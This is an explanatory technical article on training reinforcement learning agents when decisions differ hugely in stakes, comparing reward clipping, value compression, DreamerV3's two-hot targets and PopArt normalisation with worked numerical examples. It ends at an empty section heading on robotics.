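# Training reinforcement learning on decisions whose stakes differ by orders of magnitude

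## When a few decisions matter far more than the rest

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, a training process scores the result with a number called the reward, and the system becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and language models.

The usual argument for working this way is the "reward hypothesis", which Abel and Herrmann (2025) credit to Sutton and Littman in *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh. The hypothesis is that whatever people mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. On that view, the size of a reward matters. If rewards are in dollars, one decision that makes a difference of $10,000 counts as much as a million decisions that each make a difference of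 one cent.

A *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose actions. It assigns a probability to each action available in a given situation. In most current systems, a neural network computes these probabilities, and training changes the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, which may involve thousands of decisions or only one. In the examples below, each episode is one decision. The *total reward* is the expected reward of an episode when situations arise at their natural frequency. Most methods for handling unequal decisions aim to raise the total reward without distorting it.

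To raise it, the training process needs to know which way to move the parameters. It runs the policy on a batch of episodes and works out the *advantage* of each action, meaning how much better the action did than the average for that situation. If attempts at some question earn 6 points on average and one answer earns 10, that answer has an advantage of 4. The *policy gradient* is the direction in which to change the parameters so that expected reward goes up, and the training process estimates it by averaging, over the sampled episodes, the quantity

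A(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the situation, y the action, A the advantage, and π(y | x) the probability that the policy gave to the action. The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction in parameter space that increases the expression after it fastest. Each update moves the parameters a short way along the estimated gradient, which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The *learning rate*, written η, sets how far the parameters move. A rate that is too low wastes data, but raising it too far makes each step overshoot and undo earlier progress.

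The advantage multiplies everything else in that formula, so doubling all the rewards doubles every step. This is harmless when decisions are of roughly similar importance, but it causes problems when their *stakes* vary widely. The stakes of a decision are how much better the best available action is than a poor one, measured in some fixed unit. We use dollars for now, though the choice of unit matters.

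### Christiano's statement of the problem

"Thoughts on reward engineering", an essay in Paul Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* (2018), a sequence on one approach to making AI systems do what people want, briefly describes the difficulty. The essay was posted on the AI Alignment Forum in late January 2019 and summarised that month in *Alignment Newsletter #43* (Shah, 2019). It covers six difficulties in turning a person's preferences into a reward, all of which Christiano regards as the straightforward part of the job. The fourth is that a user might pay one cent to influence one decision and $10,000 to influence another. For simplicity, the essay considers an agent that takes a single action, which a human overseer or a team of engineers then scores.

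How much the difference in stakes matters depends on how often large decisions come up. If they are about as common as small ones, the small ones can safely be ignored. With equal numbers of decisions in every tenfold range from a cent to $10,000, the top range holds about 90% of the value at stake, and everything below $100 holds about 1%. Ordinary algorithms ignore the small decisions anyway, because scaling rewards down enough to keep the large ones from destabilizing the network leaves the small ones too small to affect training, but in this case little value is lost.

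The problem is harder when small decisions vastly outnumber large ones. A million one-cent decisions are worth as much as one $10,000 decision, so several scales may matter equally in total, and a good policy has to do well at all of them. Christiano admits that this may sound like a special case but thinks it is quite natural, though he gives no data for that. He proposes importance sampling, which draws high-stakes decisions more often than they naturally occur and scales their rewards down by the same factor.

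Shah summarizes this point by saying that if high-stakes decisions are infrequent, "all decisions are about equally important". This is less precise than the original, because rarity alone is not enough. The frequency of decisions has to fall at the same rate as their stakes rise, and even then only whole ranges of stakes are equally important. A single $10,000 decision still matters a million times as much as a single one-cent decision.

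If the largest decisions are extremely rare, the training data may contain only a handful of them or none, so there is little to learn from. Christiano treats this as simply a hard learning problem. Practice on smaller decisions helps to the extent that a $10,000 decision resembles a $10 one, and simulation may catch obvious mistakes. Rare catastrophes, which have only a downside, present the same problem, and researchers have developed methods specifically for them.

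### Power laws and the exponent of 1

For the situation in which every scale matters, Christiano's example is a power law "with an exponent of 1". A power law is a distribution in which the chance of exceeding a size s falls as a fixed power of s:

P(S > s) ∝ s^(-a)

The number a is the *tail exponent*. When a is 1, decisions worth more than $100 are a tenth as common as those worth more than $10, and decisions worth more than $1,000 are a hundredth as common.

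To see what each range contributes, write P(S > s) = c/s for some constant c. The density, which gives the relative frequency of stakes close to s, is minus the derivative of this, or c × s^(-2). A range of stakes contributes to the mean the integral of s times the density. For the tenfold range from b to 10b that is

∫ s × c s^(-2) ds = c ∫ (1/s) ds = c (ln 10b − ln b) = c ln 10 ≈ 2.303c

The result does not depend on the starting point b, so the range from one cent to ten cents contributes exactly as much as the range from $1,000 to $10,000.

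The exponent of 1 in Christiano's essay must be the tail exponent, because he says that all scales matter equally. Some writers quote the exponent of the density instead. On that convention, an exponent of 1 would mean a density proportional to 1/s, which puts equal numbers of decisions in every tenfold range of stakes. Each range would then contribute ten times as much as the one below it, and small decisions would hardly count.

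For other values of a, the same integral shows that each tenfold range of stakes contributes 10^(1−a) times as much value as the one below it. If a is below 1, the higher ranges therefore hold more of the value. With a = 0.5 and stakes running from a cent to $10,000, the top range holds about 68% of the value and comes up roughly 216 times in 100,000 episodes, so a training process has a fair amount of data on the decisions that matter most. The lower ranges hold more of the value once a is above 1. With a = 1.5, the lowest range holds about 68%, while the top range holds about 0.2% and would almost never appear. Values of a near 1 are difficult for training because the top range holds as much value as any other but has almost no examples.

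### Six ranges of stakes

For example, if stakes range from $0.01 to $10,000 with a tail exponent of 1, the constant c is almost exactly $0.01 and the mean stake is 0.01 × ln(1,000,000), or about $0.138.

| Stakes | Share of decisions | Expected number in 100,000 episodes | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 to $0.10 | 90% | 90,000 | $0.023 |
| $0.10 to $1 | 9% | 9,000 | $0.023 |
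| $1 to $10 | 0.9% | 900 | $0.023 |
| $10 to $100 | 0.09% | 90 | $0.023 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 0.009% | 9 | $0.023 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 0.0009% | 0.9 | $0.023 |

Over 100,000 natural episodes, each range accounts for about $2,300 of stakes. The bottom range contributes 90,000 decisions worth two or three cents each, while the top range contributes an average of 0.9 decisions worth around $2,560 each. About two in five runs would contain no top-range decision, and in those runs the policy would get no direct practice on a sixth of the value.

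### Why one learning rate cannot suit every range

Suppose a policy chooses between two options, one worth S dollars and the other worth nothing. It has a single parameter θ for this decision and chooses the better option with probability 1/(1 + e^(-θ)), so θ = 0 means an even chance. At θ = 0, the average reward is S/2, so the better option has an advantage of S/2 and the worse one has an advantage of −S/2. A policy-gradient update with learning rate η then raises θ by ηS/4, whichever option the policy chose.

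Suppose a sensible step in θ is 0.1, which raises the chance of choosing well from 50% to about 52.5%. A $10,000 decision then needs a learning rate of 0.00004. At that rate, a one-cent decision moves θ by one ten-millionth, and the policy would need about 33 million one-cent episodes to reach a 90% chance of choosing well. The example above has only 90,000 episodes in its bottom range.

Tuning the learning rate to the one-cent decision instead gives η = 40. The first $10,000 decision then moves θ by 100,000, and the policy will in practice never try the other option again. The jump is toward the better option in this toy problem, but real rewards are noisy, and a good choice that turned out badly would lock the policy into the wrong option just as firmly. A compromise of η = 0.04, which suits $10 decisions, gets the one-cent decisions to 90% after about 33,000 episodes, which is tolerable.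 But a $10,000 decision still moves θ by 100 in one step, a thousand times too far.

Neural networks use many of the same parameters for every decision, so practice on a $10 decision can help with a $10,000 one. But one oversized update can also make the policy worse at thousands of low-stakes decisions. If each kind of decision had its own parameters, an engineer could mostly avoid this problem by giving each kind its own learning rate.

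Averaging over a bigger batch before each step reduces the noise, but slowly. In the six-range example, the standard deviation of the stakes is about $10, or about 72 times their mean. The error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of episodes, so estimating even the mean stake to within about 10% takes roughly 520,000 episodes. Nearly all of that noise comes from the highest-stakes range, which supplies a sixth of the mean but 90% of the mean square.

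### What real prices look like

Direct data on stakes are scarce, so prices have to serve as a proxy. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, from 3D modelling and architecture to video and data analysis, and recorded the cost of each as reported by the professional who did it. The median was $200 and the mean $632.60. A Neurohive news article about the dataset, also titled *Remote Labor Index*, gives a range of $9 to $22,500 and describes the distribution as close to log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the prices roughly follow a bell curve.

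A log-normal curve is not a power law, and the difference shows once the money is sorted into ranges. The median and mean are enough to fix the curve:

| Price | Share of projects | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10 | 2% | under 0.1% |
| $10 to $100 | 30% | 2% |
| $100 to $1,000 | 53% | 30% |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 14% | 53% |
| Over $10,000 | 0.5% | 14% |

These shares come from the fitted curve, not from counting the projects. Projects above about $2,000 account for half the money but only some 6% of all projects. Around that price the curve resembles a power law with a tail exponent of 1, and at higher prices it falls faster. This is a milder form of the problem in Christiano's example, because only two or three neighbouring ranges matter here, while in his example all of them matter equally. The 240 projects are too few to show whether the very top of the market follows a power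 law, since the fitted curve predicts only about one project above $10,000.

Prices are also an imperfect measure of stakes. A client may pay $200 for a floor plan on which a far more expensive building depends. The dataset prices whole jobs, not the many small choices within them, where one-cent stakes would be. The way jobs were selected also plays some part. Mazeika and colleagues bought existing work samples from freelancers for an average of $41 each and left out jobs that need a team or contact with the client, although the completion times match those of a random sample of jobs on the freelancing platform Upwork.

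Even this moderate spread changes which system looks better. In the original tests, Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%, but GPT-5's projects were worth $1,180 and Grok 4's $858. A reward of one point per finished project would therefore favour Grok 4, while a reward in dollars would favour GPT-5. Grok 4's five successes and GPT-5's four are too few to show which model is better, but anyone training a model on these projects would have to make the same choice about what to count. Manus, the agent with the highest completion rate at 2.5%, earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

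Success rates have risen a good deal since. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best rate of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, and no drop in success on jobs that take humans longer. Neurohive gives a correlation of 0.785 between price and completion time on a logarithmic scale, so expensive projects are probably not much harder for these models than cheap ones. If so, that helps training, because a model that failed every expensive job would get the same reward on every attempt. Every advantage would then be zero, and the model could learn nothing from those attempts under any learning rate or sampling scheme.

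## Clipping or compressing rewards

The simplest way to stop one large reward from damaging a network is to shrink the reward before training on it. Researchers have done this since the first big success of deep reinforcement learning, the deep Q-network (DQN) agent that Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2015. DQN learned to play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, from the screen image. It used the same *hyperparameters* (settings, such as the learning rate, that engineers choose before training) for every game.

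DQN trains a network to estimate the *value* of each action rather than adjusting action probabilities directly. An action's value is the expected sum of the rewards that follow it, discounted so that later rewards count slightly less. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate toward a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Large rewards therefore produce large errors between estimate and target, and the size of the error affects the size of the update, much as the advantage does in a policy gradient.

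The highest possible scores in Atari games range from 10 points in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023). To handle that range, Mnih and colleagues used *reward clipping*, which replaced every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1.

Clipping removes the difference between large and small rewards in Ms. Pac-Man. A pellet is worth 10 points, and the four ghosts a player can eat after taking a power pill are worth 200, 400, 800 and 1,600, according to *Analysis of Agent Expertise in Ms. Pac-Man using Value-of-Information-based Policies* (2017). Together the ghosts are worth as much as 300 pellets, but after clipping they count the same as four. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues pointed out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*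 (2016) that the agent then maximises how often it scores rather than how much. Their clipped agent went after ghosts no more readily than pellets, while one trained on the full rewards hunted ghosts and scored higher. *Graying the black box* (2016), an analysis of trained DQN agents, also found a clear effect of clipping in a game where an occasional bonus box was worth 100 points and an ordinary brick was worth 1.

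### The case for clipping

Clipping makes training more stable. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that the typical size of the gradient varied across 57 Atari games by more than six orders of magnitude without clipping and by almost four with it. When gradients vary by six orders of magnitude, any single learning rate is far too small for some games or far too large for others.

The lost information also matters less than one might expect, because an agent that scores often in an Atari game usually scores a lot. In Time Pilot, the agent with full rewards learned to shoot a mothership quickly for many points at once and move on to the next level. The agent with clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and this safer strategy earned more over a long game. Both agents planned only about a dozen seconds ahead, which may be why pursuing the large reward earned less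 over the whole game. Across all 57 games, the median gain from using full rewards was only 0.4%, even with PopArt normalising value targets to keep training stable.

Sullivan and colleagues later ran a broader test with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm. They removed clipping and added several techniques that a newer agent, DreamerV3, uses to handle large rewards. These techniques recovered most of the performance that PPO lost without clipping, but PPO still did slightly worse than it did with clipping, which they call "a simple and strong baseline that is hard to beat". The comparison used real game scores, even though the clipped agents were trained only on clipped rewards.

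All of this evidence comes from games in which the number of rewards is a good guide to their sum. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes clipping as acceptable in many Atari experiments but warns that it can hide important trade-offs in areas such as healthcare or drone control.

### Clipping the six ranges at $1

In the six-range example, the two ranges below $1 contribute $0.046 to the mean stake, and the four above it contribute $0.092, or two thirds of the total. Clipping at $1 doesn't change the lower two ranges. The 1% of decisions worth more than $1 now count for $1 each, so together they contribute $0.010. The mean stake falls to 0.046 + 0.010 = $0.056, and the share from decisions above $1 falls to 0.010/0.056, or about 18%.

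| Stakes | Share of total before clipping | Share after clipping at $1 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 to $0.10 | 16.7% | 41% |
| $0.10 to $1 | 16.7% | 41% |
| $1 to $10 | 16.7% | 16% |
| $10 to $100 | 16.7% | 1.6% |
| $100 to $1,000 | 16.7% | 0.16% |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 16.7% | 0.016% |

With clipping, one learning rate works for decisions of every size. At η = 0.4, any decision worth $1 or more moves the single parameter θ by 0.1, a sensible step. On one-cent decisions, the policy reaches a 90% chance of choosing well after about 3,300 episodes, well under the 90,000 that the bottom range supplies.

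The distorted shares matter only for some kinds of decision. If each decision is a choice between S dollars and nothing, clipping never makes the worse option look better, so a policy with separate parameters for each kind of decision would still learn to choose well everywhere. But clipping turns a choice between $5 and $10,000 into a choice between two rewards of 1, so the agent can't learn which is better. It also undervalues risky options, making a 30% chance of $10,000 look worse than a certain $1. And if decisions compete for the agent's time or for the network's shared parameters, training will favour the low-stakes ones.

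### Compressing values instead of rewards

Another approach leaves the rewards alone and changes the scale on which the network represents values. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, proposed it as a replacement for clipping. They gave the example of a bowling game with a single throw, where clipping makes knocking down one pin as good as knocking down all ten. Their network learns a compressed version of each value, using the function

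h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz, with ε = 0.01

To build a training target, the algorithm undoes the compression on the network's estimate for the next step, adds the reward in its original units, and compresses the result:

target = h(r + γ h⁻¹(Q))

r is the reward, Q is the network's compressed estimate for the best next action, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. h turns $0.01 into about 0.005 and $10,000 into about 199, so a ratio of a million to one shrinks to about 39,000 to one.

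If each action has a certain outcome, the best action still has the highest compressed value because h always increases. Pohlen and colleagues prove that the method then finds the same best policy as it would without compression. With random outcomes, however, the network learns the average of the compressed outcomes rather than the compressed average, which changes the objective by making the agent averse to risk. Suppose one option pays $100 for certain and the other pays $10,000 with a 2% chance and otherwise nothing. The second is worth $200 on average, but its average compressed value is 0.02 × 199, or about 4.0, while h(100) is about 10.0. The agent will therefore take the $100, and it values the gamble at only about $22.

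The paper acknowledges that the solution may differ when outcomes are random. In that case, its proof that training converges to a single solution requires a discount factor below about 0.02, but the experiments used 0.999.

The method still worked well in practice. The full agent, which also learned from human demonstrations, beat the average human player in 40 of 42 Atari games. Removing the compression made performance significantly worse in a test on six games, although training remained stable.

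### How DreamerV3 handles large values

DreamerV3 avoids the problem with random outcomes. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues built it to handle more than 150 tasks with one set of hyperparameters, and described it in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). *Nature* published a later version in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. The agent has three networks: a world model that predicts what will follow from each action, a critic that estimates the value of each situation, and an actor that chooses the actions. The actor and critic train on sequences that the world model generates.

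The compression function is a logarithm that also works for zero and negative numbers:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

The inverse of symlog is symexp(x) = sign(x) × (e^|x| − 1). Symlog barely changes numbers near zero but turns 10,000 into about 9.2, so its effect depends on the unit of reward. It reduces the ratio between $10,000 and one cent from a million to about 930 if rewards are in dollars, and to about 20 if they are in cents.

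Training a network to predict the symlog of a reward would bring back the problem with averages. For a 1% chance of $10,000, the average symlog is about 0.092, and undoing the compression gives about ten cents instead of $100. Hafner and colleagues predict the symlog directly for sensor readings, but they use *two-hot* targets for rewards and values.

The network outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of bins instead of a single number. The bins range from symexp(−20) to symexp(20), or about −485 million to 485 million, and are close together near zero and far apart at the extremes. When a target falls between two bins, the weight is split between them so that their weighted average equals the target. With bins at $9,000 and $10,500, for example, a target of $10,000 puts one third of the weight on the lower bin and two thirds on the upper. The network learns to match these weights,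 and its estimate is the average of the bin positions, weighted by their probabilities.

That average is in dollars, not logarithms, so a 1% chance of $10,000 is correctly valued at $100. The update depends only on the difference between the predicted and target probabilities, so an error in the $10,000 bin can't produce a larger update than one in the ten-cent bin. This changes how the network represents values but not the objective, even when outcomes are random. However, it requires very accurate probabilities, because wrongly placing one millionth of the probability on the $10,000 bin shifts an estimate by a cent.

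The actor's updates instead use the return (the sum of future rewards) minus the critic's estimate, divided by max(1, S). S is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns in a batch, smoothed over time. Using percentiles stops a few extreme returns from setting the scale, and never dividing by less than 1 prevents the agent from magnifying noise when rewards are rare. The division also keeps rewards in balance with a small fixed bonus for acting randomly, which encourages exploration.

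This scaling handles differences between tasks, but not differences within one. In the six-range example, if every decision paid its full stakes, the 5th and 95th percentiles would be about one cent and 20 cents. The gap is below $1, so the divisor would be 1 and a $10,000 surprise would reach the actor at full size. Measuring returns in cents would make the divisor about 19, but every return would be divided by the same number, so the ratio between the largest and smallest stakes would still be a million to one. DreamerV3 also caps the size of its gradients, which would limit the damage from such a surprise.

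### How much these devices help

The *Nature* version tested DreamerV3 on 14 tasks, removing one technique at a time. Two adjustments to world-model training mattered most, followed by return scaling and two-hot targets. Each technique was critical for some tasks and made little difference to others. In tests of an earlier version, symlog predictions did better than normalising rewards by a running standard deviation, and slightly better than a square-root compression like the one Pohlen and colleagues used.

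BSuite, a collection of small diagnostic tasks, gives more direct figures. Five of its tasks come in an ordinary version and in versions with all the rewards multiplied by a constant. Averages from the scores that Hafner and colleagues report are:

| Agent | Ordinary rewards | Rescaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| DQN | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| PPO | 0.60 | 0.60 |

DreamerV3 scores highest on the rescaled tasks, and its score drops much less than DQN's. PPO's score doesn't drop, though it starts lower. These tests change all of a task's rewards together, so they don't show how any of the agents would handle one-cent and $10,000 decisions in the same task.

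DreamerV3's best-known result does not show this either. DreamerV3 was the first agent to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data or a sequence of easier tasks. But it received one point for each of 12 milestones, so collecting a diamond earned the same reward as collecting a log.

Not all of these devices help other algorithms. When Sullivan and colleagues added them to PPO one at a time, symlog predictions greatly improved results on Atari with unclipped rewards, but two-hot targets generally made PPO worse. On simulated robots, where returns on every task were already between 0 and 1,000, none of the devices clearly helped.

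### Learning values by classification

Two-hot targets turn predicting a number into *classification*, which means choosing among a fixed set of categories. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea more widely by comparing the usual squared-error training with three ways of spreading a target over bins. Two-hot uses the two nearest bins. HL-Gauss centers a bell curve on the target and gives each bin the area under its part of the curve, covering about six bins in the paper's standard setting. C51 learns a distribution of possible returns, so it can distinguish a 1% chance of a large sum from a certain small one.

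HL-Gauss gave the best results overall. Compared with squared error, it improved performance by about 30% on single Atari games with one type of large network, by 67% on robotic manipulation, and by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1 when one network learned several Atari games. The paper attributes most of the benefit to better handling of noisy targets and targets that shift during training. The results therefore support using classification to train values, but not specifically as a remedy for unequal stakes.

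Their bins are also evenly spaced. If 255 even bins covered $0 to $10,000, they would be about $39 apart, and a value of one cent would put a weight of only 0.025% on the second bin and the rest on the zero bin. DreamerV3 places its first bin above zero at about 17 cents, so the same value puts a weight of about 6% on that bin.

A narrow range of bins brings clipping back, because values beyond the last bin are cut off. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives −10 to 10 as the usual range. Sullivan and colleagues found that the range had a large effect on PPO and that very wide ranges hurt performance, possibly because they left fewer bins for the values that came up.

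### What researchers use now

Recent work still uses several of these techniques. *DreamerNav*, a 2025 paper on robot navigation, names DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 as two leading world-model methods, and TD-MPC2 uses the same percentile scaling of returns. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) builds on DreamerV3 and keeps return normalisation, although some of its settings leave certain targets out of the statistics. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, the next agent in the Dreamer series, which divides each part of its training loss by a running estimate of that part's typical size so that no one part dominates.

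### Compression adds no high-stakes cases

A network with suitable bins can represent a $10,000 outcome without damage, but it still has to encounter such outcomes to learn from them. In the two-option example, a policy that starts with steps of 0.1 needs about 33 encounters with a kind of decision to reach a 90% chance of choosing well. Decisions in the top range come up 0.9 times per 100,000 episodes. Unless the policy also learns from similar decisions, it would need about 3.7 million episodes to encounter 33 of these, however the network represents their value.

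DreamerV3 has a related difficulty with rare rewards. *DreamSmooth* (2023) examined its reward predictions in Crafter, a simple survival game that rewards particular achievements, and found that the world model missed most of the rewards, even though it already used two-hot targets. Spreading each reward over neighbouring time steps improved the predictions for 15 of 19 achievements. But smoothing can only help with rewards that the agent has already found, and the game's other three achievements, beyond these 19, never appeared in the training data, with or without smoothing.

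## Normalising rewards and value targets

Unlike clipping, normalisation can bring rewards and value targets into a range that suits the network while keeping the original objective. Dividing every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, because a decision worth twice as much as another is still worth twice as much afterwards. However, nobody knows the right divisor before training starts, and it changes as the agent improves and earns more reward.

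Van Hasselt and colleagues designed PopArt ("Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets") to find the divisor for a value network's targets during training.

### How PopArt works

A neural network computes in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. PopArt treats the last layer separately. Let h(x) be what the lower layers compute about a situation x. The last layer, with weights w and a constant b, turns this into a normalised value n(x), and the algorithm then converts n(x) back to the original units:

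n(x) = w · h(x) + b

value = σ × n(x) + μ

Here μ and σ are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the targets. When a new target Y arrives, the algorithm first updates μ and ν, the running average of the squared targets, and works out σ from them:

μ_new = (1 − β)μ + βY

ν_new = (1 − β)ν + βY²

σ_new = √(ν_new − μ_new²)

The number β sets how fast the estimates follow new data. Changing μ and σ would also change the network's estimate for every situation, so the second step adjusts the last layer to cancel the change exactly:

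w_new = (σ / σ_new) w

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new) / σ_new

Only then does the algorithm normalise the target to (Y − μ_new)/σ_new and take an ordinary gradient step toward it.

Suppose μ is $0.10, σ is $1 and β is 0.0001, and a target of $10,000 arrives. The mean rises to about $1.10 and σ to about $100, so the normalised target is just under 100, compared with about 10,000 under the old statistics. If the network had valued a situation at $0.60, the second step keeps that value at $0.60, whereas without it the value would jump to $51.10.

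The size of the normalised target can never exceed √((1 − β)/β), for any data. Suppose a target Y is so large that all earlier targets are negligible. Then μ is about βY and ν is about βY², so σ is about Y√(β(1 − β)). Dividing Y − μ by σ cancels Y and leaves the limit, which is just under 100 for β = 0.0001. The limit holds only if the algorithm updates the statistics before the gradient step, because the old σ does not account for the new target and so would not limit its size.

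### Why large targets disturb the lower layers most

In ordinary gradient descent on squared error, the last layer's weights, w, change in proportion to the error. The lower layers' parameters change in proportion to the error multiplied by w, because the error reaches them through the last layer. If all the targets in a task double, the errors double, and so does w once the network has learned to produce outputs of that size. Updates to the last layer therefore double, while updates to the lower layers quadruple. Targets 1,000 times larger make the lower-layer updates a million times larger.

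Van Hasselt and colleagues see no good reason for the lower layers' updates to grow with the scale of the targets, since the last layer already accounts for that scale. They prove that PopArt gives the same results as leaving the targets alone and dividing the lower layers' updates by σ², where σ is the scale PopArt uses to normalise the targets.

The update grows with the square of the scale when the whole task is rescaled. When a single $10,000 target arrives among small ones, w still has its old size, so the first update grows only in proportion to the error. That is still enough to cause damage, as it did in the toy policy with a single learning rate.

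### A test with rare large targets

One of the PopArt experiments resembles the problem of unequal stakes. A small network received whole numbers from 0 to 1,023 in binary and had to output their ordinary values. Every thousandth sample was instead 65,535 (sixteen ones in binary), so it appeared five times in a run of 5,000 samples. It is about 128 times the average of the other targets and makes up about 11% of the sum of all targets.

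Van Hasselt and colleagues compared three methods over 50 runs each, after searching for the best settings for each method:

| Method | Best learning rate | Best β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.0003 | none | Hardly improved between large targets |
| Rescaling without preserving outputs | 0.003 | 0.0001 | Learned faster, but errors rose after each large target |
| PopArt | 0.003 | 0.32 | Much lower error than either |

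Plain gradient descent needed a low learning rate to stay stable on the large targets, and at that rate it learned little from the small ones. Rescaling the targets allowed a rate ten times higher, but each large target also shifted the network's outputs for small numbers, and this damage was limited only if the statistics changed slowly. PopArt did not need the statistics to change slowly. With β at 0.32, no normalised target can exceed about 1.5, and σ returns to roughly its usual size about 25 samples after each large target.

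RMSprop, a common optimiser that divides each parameter's updates by their recent typical size, did about as well as plain gradient descent, so at least here, using an adaptive optimiser did not remove the need to normalise the targets.

The test is easier than the six-range example. The large target always comes with the same input, so the network can learn it as a special case. The network also only has to predict numbers, not choose actions, and the large targets are far more common than $10,000 decisions.

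### PopArt on Atari

Van Hasselt and colleagues then replaced clipping with PopArt in an improved version of DQN on 57 Atari games. For 95% of the games, the median size of the gradient fell between about 1 and 20. This spread, less than two orders of magnitude, was much narrower than with clipping.

Scores improved less dramatically. PopArt did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The mean gain was 34%, far above the median of 0.4%, because scores rose enormously on a few games, such as Centipede and Gopher. Scores fell substantially on Video Pinball and Star Gunner, and on Time Pilot, where the agent went after the mothership.

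The 2016 result mattered mainly because it removed a rule that suited Atari and might suit nothing else.

### One scale leaves the ratios unchanged

The standard deviation is not always the right divisor. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, point out that adding the same amount to every reward leaves the standard deviation of the rewards unchanged. But it can greatly increase the errors, because the value of a situation now depends heavily on how many steps remain. The standard deviation of returns misses something else: it is the same whether returns change smoothly from step to step or jump about, and jumps are harder for a network to learn. They propose dividing each error by a σ that combines both kinds of information:

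σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) × E(G²)

R is the reward, G is the return and γ is the discount factor. Because γ counts as zero on the last step of an episode, it varies even if it is otherwise constant. The estimates use all the data the agent has seen. Schaul and colleagues also stress that the statistics must include an unusually large reward before the agent learns from it, and warn that ensuring this requires care when training is distributed across many machines.

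When every episode is a single decision, γ is always zero and the formula reduces to the standard deviation of the rewards. In the six-range example, this standard deviation is about $10 if each decision pays its full stakes. Dividing by it, like DreamerV3's return scaling, leaves the million-to-one ratio between the largest and smallest stakes unchanged.

For the toy policy with its single parameter θ, this normalisation is equivalent to changing the learning rate η. Dividing rewards by 10 and multiplying η by 10 gives the same updates. A single divisor can save an engineer from retuning the learning rate for each new task, but it cannot make one rate suit both the low-stakes and high-stakes decisions within a task.

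A running estimate would not stay at $10 either. With β = 0.0001, the statistics mostly reflect the last 10,000 or so episodes, which usually include at most one or two decisions above $100. For long periods σ would be closer to $1. A $10,000 decision would then raise it to about $100, and σ would take another 46,000 episodes to fall back to $10 even if no other large decision came up. During that time, one-cent decisions would count for far less in each update than before. PopArt limits the damage from a rare large decision, but it then slows learning on the small ones. The regression test avoided this by using a very large β, so the large target stopped affecting the statistics almost at once.

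### A separate scale for each task

Giving each kind of decision its own divisor does remove the ratio. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, did this for a single agent that learned all 57 Atari games together. They added PopArt to IMPALA, an agent that learns from many simulated environments in parallel. The value network has a separate output for each game i, with its own μ_i and σ_i, and the policy's updates use the normalised quantities as well:

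((G − μ_i)/σ_i − n_i(x)) × ∇ log π(y | x)

This is the ordinary policy gradient with the advantage divided by σ_i. The screen is the policy's only source of information about which game is being played.

In the scores below, 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's performance. The Atari scores are medians over games. DmLab-30 is a set of 30 tasks in a 3D world, and its scores are means over the training tasks, with each task's score capped at 100%.

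| Agent | Atari, clipped rewards | Atari, full rewards | DmLab-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% | 60.6% |
| IMPALA with PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% | 73.5% |

Without normalisation or clipping, IMPALA learned nothing on at least half the games. PopArt almost eliminated the difference in performance between full and clipped rewards. It also helped greatly with clipped rewards, because a game that gives a point every second still produces larger returns than one that gives a point every minute. To check whether the extra outputs explained the gain, Hessel and colleagues added separate outputs to IMPALA without normalisation, and that agent did slightly worse than plain IMPALA.

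The divisors varied enormously. The mean target exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber and never passed 15 in Bowling. So a point in Crazy Climber counted for far less during training than a point in Bowling. If task i comes up with probability p_i and has an expected reward of J_i, the updates follow the gradient of

Σ p_i × J_i / σ_i

rather than of the total reward, Σ p_i × J_i. The exchange rate between games also drifts, since σ_i tends to grow as the agent gets better at game i. Hessel and colleagues wanted this. Their stated aim was for every task to have a similar influence on learning, which makes sense for Atari, where points in different games have no common unit. Dollars do have one, and equal influence then becomes a decision about what to value.

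Giving each task its own scale equalises the tasks' influence only if they come up equally often. Suppose each of the six ranges of stakes counts as a task with its own σ. With a tail exponent of 1, each range has the same distribution as the one below it, with all amounts multiplied by ten, so dividing by σ makes the six distributions identical. Each range's share of the total then equals its share of decisions. The bottom range's share rises from a sixth to 90%, and the top range's falls from a sixth to 0.0009%.

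Dividing all the rewards in a range by the same positive number never changes which action is best within that range, even when outcomes are random, whereas clipping can. The rescaling does change how much each range counts relative to the others, but this matters only when ranges compete for shared parameters or for the agent's time.

### Separate scales in robotics

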